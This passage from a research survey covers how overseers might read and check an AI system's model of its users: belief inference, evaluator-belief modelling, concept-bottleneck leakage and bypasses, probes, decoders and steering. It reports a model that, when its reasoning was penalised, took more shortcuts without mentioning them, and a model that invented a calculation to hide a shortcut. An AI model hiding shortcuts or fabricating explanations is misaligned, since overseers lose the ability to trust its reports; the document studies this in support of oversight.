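Training on labelled mental states would settle which variable is a belief and which a goal, if the labels were available. Doering and colleagues took their labels from a simulator. They state that this lets them check the recovered beliefs and desires against the true values, and that behaviour alone does not identify them. Without such labels, they argue, nobody can distinguish a model that infers mental states from one that has learned something merely correlated with them.

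Chen and colleagues trained their model without belief labels, and its belief predictions were often among the best on standard text-based tests. But the assumptions came from the people who chose and worded the beliefs, and from the language model that supplied the starting scores.

The assistant could also ask the person. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's accounts of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. But a question about a specific belief, such as "Did you know that your usual train is cancelled?", is much easier to answer reliably, and asking it would settle most cases like the café example.

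### Modelling what an evaluator believed

False beliefs also matter when people train AI systems by scoring their behaviour. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes mistook a hand in front of the ball for a successful grasp, and their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes crediting the approval to what the evaluator believed had happened. If the system's training accounted for the evaluator's belief that the hand had grasped the ball, the system would learn that grasping is good.

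They assume that an evaluator cares about a fixed set of features and attaches a reward, R, to each. Two sums then describe any piece of behaviour:

true value = Σ λ · R

evaluator's score = Σ ε · R

Each sum runs over the features. λ is the degree to which a feature is actually present, and ε is the degree to which the evaluator believes it is present. In Lang and Forré's first example, a child, Alice, scores four stories.

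| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together give a reward of 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. Four scores are enough to predict how much Alice would like any other story, if the features are the right ones and the table describes what she noticed.

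The method fails when an evaluator never notices a feature. In another example, an evaluator reviews blocks of code, one of which contains a security hole that she misses. No score depends on her reward for security holes, so that reward could have any value, and a system might infer that she likes them. Adding a block in which she spots a hole solves the problem, even though she still misses the other one. If she gives 1 to a block she thinks is merely valid and −4 to one she thinks is valid but insecure, her reward for a security hole must be −5.

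Lang and Forré prove a general formula for what remains uncertain:

ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

E is the function that turns rewards into the evaluator's scores, and ker(E) contains every change to the rewards that leaves all those scores the same. V is the set of rewards that prior knowledge allows. Λ turns the changes that V still allows into differences in true value. If those differences are all zero, the belief model is called complete, and the scores determine the true values. Prior knowledge can replace missing data. For example, if children who like scary stories are known to dislike moral lessons to the same degree, Alice's scores for stories 1, 2 and 4 are enough to determine the true values.

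None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, because Lang and Forré assume that the evaluator's beliefs are known and that she adds up rewards correctly. Those assumptions determine which goals a system infers. Since ε · R equals (−ε) · (−R), a system that modelled her beliefs as −ε instead of ε would still fit every score, but it would infer −R, the opposite of what she wants.

Nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement by introducing belief model covering. One model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and scores that the other allows. A covering model that is also complete gives the right true values, even if its features differ from the evaluator's. However, a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and sometimes more. In their example, a hand can press a button on a small grid, which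 the evaluator sees only from one side. A model that allows any rewards for pressing might reward it in one position and punish it in the mirror-image position, and no one could detect the mistake from the evaluator's scores because the two positions look the same to her. A model that gives mirror images equal rewards still covers the evaluator's beliefs and has no such ambiguity.

For real systems, they suggest using a large AI model's internal representations in place of λ. To stand in for ε, the same model would have to miss whatever the evaluator misses, which they suggest achieving by prompting it to think "like a typical human evaluator", fine-tuning it, or using an earlier, less capable version. The system would use the ε representations to learn rewards that reproduce the evaluator's scores, then apply those rewards to the λ representations. They call imitating human blind spots the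 most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it.

Such a system might learn better from mistaken evaluators, but overseers might still be unable to look up what beliefs the system had attributed to the evaluator. The theory requires only that some translation exists from the model's internal numbers to human concepts, not that anyone can find it.

### Finding an operator's goals inside a world model

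*Finding Goals in the World Model*, from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, proposes looking for a person's goals in a capable AI system's predictions. The system would have a world model trained only to predict observations and a separate search for good actions. One program would find the operator, the person whose goals the system should serve, among the processes that the world model represents. Another would infer the operator's utility function, U, which scores possible futures. The search would then look for actions that maximise U.

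The inference weighs each candidate utility function in two ways:

P(U | operator's policy) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well by U)

K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U, so the top of the fraction is larger for simpler goals. The bottom is smaller for goals that the operator is good at achieving, which also makes the fraction larger. If only one random policy in a thousand would do as well as the operator at making money, the hypothesis that the operator wants money gets a thousand times more weight.

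A reader objected that Armstrong's result seemed to apply here. The team replied that the formula also favours intelligent agents, which is an assumption beyond simplicity. The formula does remove two of the absurd readings. If the operator wants nothing, every random policy does equally well, so that hypothesis gains nothing. If the operator wants to lose money, nearly every random policy does better than the operator's, so that hypothesis gains almost nothing.

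The greedy reading, in which the operator's goal is to do exactly what the operator does, is harder to exclude. The operator achieves this goal perfectly and almost no random policy could match it, so the reading scores very well on the intelligence term. It scores badly only on the simplicity term, because its utility function has to specify the whole policy. Whether the reading is excluded therefore depends on the balance between the two terms, which the team expects to set by trial and error on simpler agents whose goals are known.

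The formula could also mislead in the case that matters most to an assistant, when people are bad at achieving the goals they would endorse. The team accepts that the method might then find a simple goal that the operator would reject, though they think this is less likely than the alternative. For example, if a woman keeps missing family dinners she wants to attend, the method could treat her as someone who is very good at avoiding her family.

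The team implemented the inference only for a very small example, and nobody knows how to list the processes that a neural network's world model represents. A search for intelligent agents might return a chess program or even evolution instead of the operator. One commenter thought that a tool that could extract the operator's whole policy should also be able to identify the operator's preferences directly, which would make the formula unnecessary.

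Another commenter proposed a different standard, that the system should model people as they want to be modelled. It would use what it infers about their preferences to help choose its model of them. For the woman outside the café, that might mean showing her both explanations of her walk and using her views to choose between them. The commenter had not tried to formalise the idea, because a formal version would still have hidden the hard problems in its parameters.

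## Testing whether a system acts on what its module says

Suppose the assistant outside the café has a module with an entry called "wants coffee", and the entry is right about every customer. An overseer who reads it could still misunderstand why the assistant acts as it does. The entry may carry information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call leakage. Or the part of the assistant that makes decisions may get information about the customer from outside the module, which is a bypass.

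### How a correct entry can mislead

Take 100 customers approaching a café that is open. As in the priors of the café table, 80 of them want coffee, and 16 of those 80 wrongly think the café is closed. The assistant should message those 16 and leave everyone else alone. Training might produce these entries:

| Customer | Number | "Wants coffee" | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants coffee, thinks the café is open | 64 | 0.9 | Stays silent |
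| Wants coffee, thinks the café is closed | 16 | 0.8 | Sends a message |
| Wants tea | 20 | 0.1 | Stays silent |

If any value above 0.5 counts as a yes, the entry is right about all 100 customers. But the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 encodes what a customer believes about the café, and the assistant acts on that difference. An overseer would probably read 0.8 as slightly less confidence that the customer wants coffee. If the customer then confirmed that she does, and the overseer raised the entry to 0.9, the assistant would withhold the message she needs.

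For a bypass, suppose the assistant recommends the café whenever this score is above 0.5:

score = 0.1 × "wants coffee" + 0.9 × share of her past orders that were coffee

A customer with an entry of 0.9 and a past share of 0.8 scores 0.81. She says she has given up coffee, so the overseer changes the entry to 0. Her score falls only to 0.72, and the assistant still recommends the café. A search for leakage would find nothing wrong, because the entry contains only what its name describes.

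### The first demonstrations

Most of the evidence on leakage comes from concept bottlenecks that classify images, because researchers have the true value of each concept. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained networks to grade arthritis from knee X-rays using only one of ten clinical concepts at a time, and compared each network with a predictor that received the concept's true value. When they trained the network's two steps together, its errors were 0.44 to 0.50, while the predictor's were 0.59 to 0.80. An estimate of a concept should not be more useful than the true value, so the estimates must have carried other information from the X-ray. When they trained the steps independently, so that the second step learned from the true values, the errors were 0.58 to 0.79, close to the predictor's.

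Training the steps one after the other does not always prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) first trained a network to estimate whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two estimates. None of the images showed a 4 or a 5, so the true answers were always "no" and could not help. The second network was still right 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The estimated probability that a digit is a 4 also reflects how much it looks like a 4, which varies among the other digits.

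### Measuring a leak

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define a score for how much an entry reveals about the system's task beyond what its label should:

concepts-task leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here c is the true value of the concept, ĉ is the entry and y is the correct answer to the task, such as whether to send the message. H(y) is the uncertainty about y, and I is how much of that uncertainty c or ĉ removes. In the café example, knowing whether a customer really wants coffee removes about 9 per cent of the uncertainty about whether she needs a message. The entry removes all of it, so the score is 0.91. A second score measures how much information each entry in a pair gives about the other.

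An entry's accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two networks that had learned both the concepts and the task almost perfectly from artificial images. They replaced every estimated concept with its true value. One network did as well as a classifier trained on the true values, and the other scored 67 percentage points lower than that classifier. The only difference between the networks was that the second one's training had put less weight on the concept labels.

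These scores can miss a bypass. A design called ECBM predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, yet *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a concepts-task score of only 0.002 for it, which looks better than the 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a check that should catch both problems. It shuffles the concept labels among the training examples, so they carry no information about the image or the answer, and then retrains the system. If the system still predicts well, the information is reaching the answer in some other way.

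### Remedies and their cost in accuracy

The most direct way to stop the leak is to round every entry to yes or no before the decision, but this removes information the assistant needs. In the café example, the first two rows of the table would look the same, so the assistant would have to message all 80 coffee drinkers or none. It is better to add an entry for "thinks the café is closed", so that the information has a label. Leakage is often a sign that such an entry is missing. When Parisini and colleagues removed some of the concepts, they detected more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

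Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that standard training requires each entry to predict its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information. They add a penalty for any part of an entry that the concept's true value cannot predict. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with one trained under their strongest penalty. "Leaked" is the average percentage by which the entries reduced uncertainty about relevant but unlisted features.

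| Images | Leaked, ordinary | Leaked, penalised | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (artificial) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (artificial) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On the artificial images, the listed concepts carry little information about the right answer, so nearly all the ordinary network's accuracy came from leakage. On the photographs, the penalty lowered accuracy by only a few points, but on CIFAR-10 it left most of the leakage in place.

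A designer can instead add a separate channel for information that the concepts leave out. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained networks to identify birds from an incomplete list of 22 concepts. Independent training reached 47.6 per cent accuracy. A network with 500 extra unnamed numbers reached 73.3 per cent, and it still improved when people corrected its concepts, because its training had included cases with every concept corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga calls such leakage benign and argues that the same partial explanation is better from an accurate model than from a poor one.

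A later paper, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), shows that this training is not enough. People rarely correct every concept, and correcting only some can make the answer worse, as it did for the robots that played tag. The researchers gave bird classifiers 50 concepts each and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the training that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, in 91.2 per cent of these orders the classifier at some point did worse on average than with no corrections. An extra penalty for harmful corrections reduced that to 51.4 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy. The harm was usually small, but the researchers also prove that it can be arbitrarily large even when a network comes arbitrarily close to meeting the proposed conditions for benign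 leakage.

The case for unnamed channels is weaker when the subject is a person. A bird classifier that uses an unlisted feature, such as tail shape, harms nobody. But in a travel assistant, the 500 numbers could encode how desperate the customer is and how much more she would pay, and an overseer would particularly want to know if they did.

### Whether parts keep to their jobs

A module with its own sub-network may still not keep to its own job. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna (2021) trained two sub-networks that had to communicate to solve a task. They took on distinct roles only when there were extremely few connections between them. With even a moderate number, their functions became entangled. A customer module that exchanges many numbers with the booking part may therefore do some of the booking, and the booking part may do some of the customer modelling.

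*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) distinguishes specialisation, where a part performs its own function, from reuse, where the network uses the same part wherever it needs that function. An overseer needs both, because correcting one copy of the system's model of a customer's beliefs would leave any other copies in use.

Making groups of neurons compete for inputs during training can encourage them to specialise. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), accuracy stayed close to normal, and the groups came to respond to different classes of input. But competition may not separate beliefs from goals, as an overseer might want. It might produce one group of neurons for commuters and another for tourists, each mixing beliefs with goals.

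A designer can also control which parameters learn from which errors by blocking, at chosen points, the error signals that training passes back through the network. Verghese and colleagues let their penalty for harmful corrections change the unnamed numbers and the final step but not the concept estimates, because otherwise the network might have lowered the penalty by making those estimates less accurate. In the travel assistant, a designer could train the belief entry only on evidence about beliefs, such as whether the customer opened the cancellation notice, and block all errors from bookings. Training would then not push the entry to store other facts that help with bookings. The entry might still leak a little information, as the digit estimates did, and the booking part could still use the customer's order history to form its own model of her.

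### Four tests for an overseer

The crudest test is to remove the module's output. Replacing it with the average output for many customers is safer than setting it to zero, because a network may behave strangely when it receives values it has never seen. If the bookings stay the same, the assistant did not need the module for those customers, though it might for others. If the bookings get worse, the output mattered, but perhaps only because it leaked other information. Retraining the system without the module, as Doering and colleagues did with their weak belief channel, instead shows whether the system can learn to manage without it, which may be true even of a system that currently depends on the module.

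Editing one entry tests whether the system uses it as its label suggests. The overseer should write down the expected result first. For example, changing "knows about the cancellation" from yes to no should produce a warning and should not change the class of ticket. Getting that result across many customers is good evidence that the entry affects the decision in the right way. If nothing changes, the system may be bypassing the module, or the entry may not matter for this customer. A strange result may come from the edit itself, because changing one value while leaving related ones alone can create a combination that never occurred in training, as Verghese and colleagues note.

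To avoid such combinations, the overseer can swap one customer's entire module state for another's. If the assistant then books what the second customer would have wanted, it is using the module. If it still books for the first customer, her details are probably bypassing the module. However, a swap moves the leaked information along with the labelled information, so it can't show which of them mattered. To help separate them, the overseer could also try copying only the second customer's readable values, rounded to yes or no. If the full swap changes the booking and the rounded copy doesn't, the decision probably depends on something the labels leave out.

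The last test requires no changes to the system. The overseer records the module's entries and the assistant's decisions, fits a simple rule linking them, and then uses the rule to predict decisions it was not fitted to.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a similar test on nine language models without separate modules. For each of 500 cases in three areas, a model answered 16 questions. The areas were screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. Three of the questions asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out. Smolin and Wilder summarised the model's belief about a case as one number, z, between 0 and 1. For each decision, they assumed:

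log-odds of answering yes = α + β · (log-odds of z)

They fitted α and β separately for each question and required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. For new cases, they estimated z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A single stated probability provided more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were harder to predict, and often said yes only at a higher probability when the question was worded as a bet.

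These results support describing a capable model as believing that a certain player is the werewolf, at least for predicting its choices. They do not show that any part of the model stores z or that changing such a part would change the vote. A customer module could pass the same test without affecting what the system does. If the module and the booking part both learn from the customer's order history, they will agree about most customers even if neither uses the other. The overseer therefore needs cases where the two would disagree, which edits and swaps can create.

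A reading taken when the customer first writes may no longer describe the belief the assistant uses when it books, because reasoning in between can change it. Smolin and Wilder repeatedly had two of the models reason about the same case and then give a probability. About half the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had followed.

### The gap between beliefs and actions

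*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, while it was making decisions. The model moved around a grid described in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The study covers 3,194 decisions and concerns the model's beliefs about its own surroundings, not about another person.

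The researchers used probes to decode the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door. They inferred how much it valued each position from the moves it made. The belief–action gap is the value the model gives up by not choosing the best move according to its own decoded beliefs:

gap = (highest expected value of any move) − (expected value of the chosen move)

If moving right had an expected value of 0.7 and the model chose a move worth 0.3, the gap would be 0.4. When the model had to choose before reasoning, the average gap was 0.467. After reasoning, it was 0.268. This improvement apparently did not come from a clearer picture of the grid, because the beliefs decoded by the probes gave the model's exact position in unfamiliar states 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and only 13 per cent afterwards.

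The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the inferred values. Before the model reasoned, those values predicted its move 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. After it reasoned, the figure was 45 per cent. Some of the apparent gap may therefore be error in the researchers' estimate of the model's values. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it, which is more direct evidence of a gap.

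Okcu and colleagues also gave the model the prompt from one decision and part of its reasoning from another. On average, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made for that prompt. Adding one sentence in favour of its second choice usually changed its decision, though less often when it was confident.

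Edits to its internal activations did much less. The researchers chose a place where they could read how decided the model was, and pushed the activations towards a particular move. This produced the intended move 3.6 per cent of the time, as often as a random push of the same size. Replacing the whole internal state over the last 12 words or word fragments of reasoning worked in 20.8 per cent of cases. The researchers caution that the model may still use the information they decoded, since they tried only certain edits in certain layers. But being able to read a belief in a network's activations does not guarantee that editing it there will change what the system does. Attempts to steer a language model's representation of its user face the same problem.

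The transplants show that written reasoning can control an action, but not that the beliefs stated in it can, because the text may also have argued for a particular move. An overseer could test the effect of a stated belief by changing only the sentence about where the wall is.

### When training penalises a readable part

Suppose an overseer finds the entry "desperate to travel, will pay more" and sees the assistant offering those customers worse prices. The company could add a training penalty whenever the entry's value is high. The assistant can avoid the penalty by no longer exploiting desperate customers, but also by recording their desperation somewhere else, such as in a slightly raised value for "wants to arrive by eight" or an unnamed number in the booking part. Training favours moving the information because exploiting those customers still earns reward.

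*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a similar case, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcut-taking to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The fall in open discussion did not mean that the model took fewer shortcuts, though someone who judged the run by reading the reasoning could have thought so. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

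Information can move in a similar way inside a concept bottleneck, which, unlike written reasoning, is a module with named entries. Parisini and colleagues studied a design that represents each concept with both a readable probability and a longer vector, and predicts from the vector. As they put more weight on getting the concepts right, leakage disappeared from the probabilities, but the vectors held more information about other concepts. An overseer who checked only the probabilities would have wrongly concluded that the leakage was gone.

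Training a module to match what customers really believe also affects its entries, but it rewards accuracy, whereas penalising an unwelcome entry rewards a low reading whether or not it is true. The company in the example would do better to penalise the unfair prices and block that penalty's error signals from reaching the entry. The penalty would then not directly affect the entry, though the booking part could still learn about desperate customers from their order histories. If the company also used the entry to decide which bookings to check for unfair prices, and penalised only the ones it caught, training could again favour hiding the information. The company could avoid this by checking a random sample of bookings without looking at the entry.

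## Reading a user model out of an undivided language model

A company that already runs its travel assistant on a large language model may not want to rebuild the assistant around a separate module for modeling customers. It could instead search the existing network for whatever information the network represents about each customer. Researchers call that representation a user model, even if no separate part of the network holds it.

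Chatbots respond to cues about their users. Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), in *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, give an example from Portuguese, in which many adjectives have masculine and feminine forms. ChatGPT used masculine forms for the user until the user mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to feminine ones. If the network stores a guess about the user's gender, an overseer might be able to read and correct it without a purpose-built module.

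### Linear probes and activation steering

As a language model processes a conversation, each layer produces a few thousand numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on conversations for which they know the answer.

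Suppose there were only two activations, with values 2 and 1, and a probe for "high income" gave them weights of 0.8 and −0.5. The weighted sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75.

Activation steering changes the activations while the model is running:

edited activations = activations + strength × direction

To make the model treat the customer as poorer, an overseer could use the probe's weights with their signs reversed as the direction, with a strength of 2. The activations would become 0.4 and 2, the probe's total would fall to −0.68, and the probability of a high income would drop to 0.34. The probe's reading has to fall because the overseer chose the edit to lower it, so a useful test would check whether the model's replies change too.

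### A dashboard for the chatbot's users

Viégas, Wattenberg and their colleagues at Harvard used both techniques on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They trained probes for the user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status. Real conversations rarely include that information, so the researchers had other chatbots play users with known attributes.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reports the accuracy of two sets of probes. One set read the model's activations after a prompt containing a question about the user, and was right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. The other set, which the researchers used for steering, read them at the end of the user's message and was right 91 to 96 per cent of the time.

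They then built a dashboard that showed people the model's guesses about them and let them change those guesses. In one of Viégas and Wattenberg's examples, someone in Boston asks how to get to Hawaii. The chatbot suggested direct or connecting flights when the user's status was set to "middle", but said there were no direct flights when it was set to "low". The answers contradict each other, and a customer who saw only the second would have no reason to suspect that it depended on a guess about income.

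In an early user study, participants were surprised that a chatbot might have such a model of them, and five felt some discomfort. One preferred to know about the model and to "see it and be able to adjust it". People enjoyed testing the system and found their own examples of bias. They also trusted the chatbot less afterwards, which seems reasonable if it gives poorer travellers worse information.

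### The user, or only the user's words

High accuracy doesn't show that the probes read a model of the user, because they might only detect words that certain users tend to write. To test how accurate a classifier could be using the text alone, Garg trained a simple one on counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters from the same conversations, without access to the language model. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

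| Attribute | Words alone | Reading probe | Steering probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Gender | 92 | 94 | 91 |
| Education | 97 | 96 | 93 |
| Socio-economic status | 96 | 97 | 95 |

The chatbots that played the users wrote messages meant to reveal each attribute, so the words alone were almost enough to identify it. Garg concludes that the published accuracies can't show whether the language model has a user model. When Garg trained the word classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 per cent, which suggests that it had partly learned GPT-3.5's style, not just the users' attributes.

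Viégas and Wattenberg tested more directly whether the probe responds to the user or only to particular words. They gave the model sentences such as "I have a Rolls-Royce car" and "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", using brands from Kia upwards, and compared the probe's readings of the user's status. They concluded that the probe captures more than simple word associations. This is better evidence than accuracy on role-played conversations, because both sentences name the same expensive car and only its owner changes. A travel assistant also has to distinguish the user from other people, for example when a customer writes that her brother has to arrive by eight.

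*What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, also tested the probes on real people. Probes trained on synthetic users identified the self-reported gender of Reddit commenters 89.5 per cent of the time. Word choice can reveal gender on Reddit too, so a word classifier trained on the same synthetic users would have been a useful comparison. The researchers also edited the user model in several chatbots and compared how they replied to 120 requests. The edits had the same effect as stating the user's attributes in the prompt, which is good evidence that the edited directions influence what the chatbots write.

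Even a probe that reads more than words needs careful interpretation. *What gives you away*, an essay on how language models form opinions of their users, points out that messages contain subtle signals as well as direct evidence such as a user saying she is a woman. Interpreting a reading also requires knowing what the probe shows without any evidence. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 that the user is male for a neutral message, and 0.5 once the user mentions being a mother. Someone who saw only the 0.5 on a dashboard would probably conclude that the message contained no evidence about gender, when its strong evidence that the user is female had just offset the default.

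### Asking a decoder what the model assumes

A probe answers one question, from a fixed set of answers. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) replaces the probe with a second language model, called a decoder, which uses the first model's activations to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The researchers train the decoder on activations paired with questions and answers. They can also steer the first model by adjusting its activations until the decoder gives the answer they want.

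Training a decoder to describe users requires a standard for correct answers. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Transluce, points out that the user's real attributes are the wrong standard, because the language model may have guessed them wrongly.

Choi and colleagues use a language model's behaviour to infer what it assumes about the user. To find out where the model assumes the user lives, they might add the question "Where can I renew my driver's license?" A reply that recommends an office in Tokyo reveals that the model assumes the user is in Japan. Another language model reads several such replies and estimates the assumption behind them. The researchers call the combined result the revealed belief.

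Their training data cover 80 attributes, including marital status and how often the user exercises. In each example, a system message (hidden instructions from the chatbot's operator) reveals one attribute, and the user then asks a question whose answer should depend on it. The researchers kept only examples where the model's replies matched the attribute, leaving about 79,000 for Llama-3.1-8B and 110,000 for Llama-3.1-70B. The decoder receives activations only from the user's message, so it can't read the answer directly from the system message.

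For a realistic test, the researchers used PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and people who had also answered a survey about themselves. With the 8B model, the decoder matched users' actual gender 61 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73 per cent of the time, better than a linear probe trained on users' actual genders. A probe trained on facts about users can therefore be a poor guide to what the model assumes about them.

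With the 70B model, the decoder identified users' gender correctly 47 per cent of the time. Asking the model directly gave the right answer 26 per cent of the time with an open question and 6 per cent with multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. But if nearly all the users are either male or female, guessing between the two at random would be right at least as often as the decoder, so this result is stronger evidence that direct questions work poorly than that the decoder works well.

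Revealed beliefs also depend on the request. When the researchers asked the models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. For gender in the 8B model, the researchers found that asking for a Wikipedia information box or an obituary didn't produce such a strong bias. They found no such requests for the other attributes or the larger model, so they used the survey answers in those cases.

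### A display that changes while the behaviour stays the same

Choi and colleagues compared a decoder that reads one middle layer with one that reads every layer. The two decoders read attributes about equally well but differed when used for steering. In one kind of test, the researchers adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a new answer, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland, and checked the model's own replies.

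Steering with the single-layer decoder changed the decoder's answer but changed the model's behaviour much less. An overseer using this decoder might see the customer's country switch to Lebanon on the screen while the assistant went on treating her as Swiss. Steering with the all-layer decoder usually changed the behaviour too. A decoder trained on LatentQA's original, more general examples read one test set almost perfectly but was worse at steering.

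The researchers also tested the decoder on edits they had designed without using it. They traced which neurons most influenced the model's prediction of a user's country and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They then strengthened the French neurons while the model processed, for instance, a message from someone who can't start the day without kimchi stew. The model became more likely to give the user's country as France, and the decoder's answers tracked this change fairly closely, though it had not been trained on such edits. Because the researchers changed the activations and left the message alone, this result makes it less likely that the decoder merely infers the country from the message's topic. The single-layer decoder did as well as the other one on this test.

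### Reducing the activations to a list of concepts

A decoder answers in plain English but gives no reasons that an overseer can check. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), also from Transluce, therefore puts a bottleneck in front of the decoder. An encoder compares the activations with 32,768 learned concepts and keeps the 16 most active for each word or word fragment. The decoder receives only those concepts and the question. The encoder never receives the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions.

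Most of the training needs no labels. The researchers take a passage of web text, encode the model's activations from the middle part and train the decoder to predict what comes next. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about users. These questions leave out two attributes, gender and age. Once the first stage had used 36 million words or word fragments, the system was about as accurate on those attributes as a LatentQA decoder that reads the activations directly, so the bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly on this task.

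An automated procedure names each concept by describing the web text that activates it most. Some names are helpful. When a system message identified the user as a woman, the active concepts included one for words such as "she", "her" and "girl". But when another message implied that the user was male, the relevant concepts were "the token 'Jeff'" in names and places, and "the name 'Luis'". The decoder can learn to associate these concepts with men, but an overseer might reasonably think the assistant had the user's name wrong.

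The list can still help an overseer check a surprising answer. Llama-3.1-8B often replies that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts the model was representing, about 30 per cent of its answers mentioned times and dates. Date-related concepts were among the most active in more than 90 per cent of cases. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected this kind of error, so the decoder's explanation was probably right.

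On harder questions, the bottleneck leaves out information that matters. In one test, the researchers asked the model for a large prime number and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked it afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to make up a clever calculation to explain its answer. The decoder revealed the use of the shortcut far more reliably, but it did best when the researchers removed the bottleneck and let it read all the activations.

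The tag-playing robots and the campus network had to make their decisions or predictions through the named variables. Here, only the explanation passes through the bottleneck of concepts, while the original model acts on its full activations. Deleting "Luis" from the list would change the decoder's description of the customer but not which train the assistant books.

### Using the model's own answers as the target

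Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, look for a compact user model that people can both read and edit. They ask a language model what it infers about a user, then train a small add-on to carry that information in 128 numbers. The method works as follows:

1. The model reads a conversation and answers a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high. Its probabilities for the options, b, are the target. The researchers average them over at least four versions of the question, with the options in different orders.
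2. One copy of the model reads only the conversation. A read map, A, compresses its activations at one layer, h, into a user vector of 128 numbers: v = A · h.
3. A second copy receives only the question, which produces activations h_q. A write map, B, adds the user vector to them: h_q′ = h_q + B · v.
4. The second copy answers the question with probabilities b̂. Training adjusts A and B to reduce D_KL(b ‖ b̂), the divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

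The language model itself never changes. The second copy doesn't receive the conversation, so everything specific to the user has to reach it through the 128 numbers.

The questions cover 13 attributes. Five are demographic: gender, continent, education, political orientation and income. The other eight concern the interaction and include the user's emotional state, trust in AI and preferred kind of evidence. The dataset contains about 58,000 conversations. About 27,000 are real chats, and the rest are adversarial prompts, which add types of users that are rare in ordinary chats.

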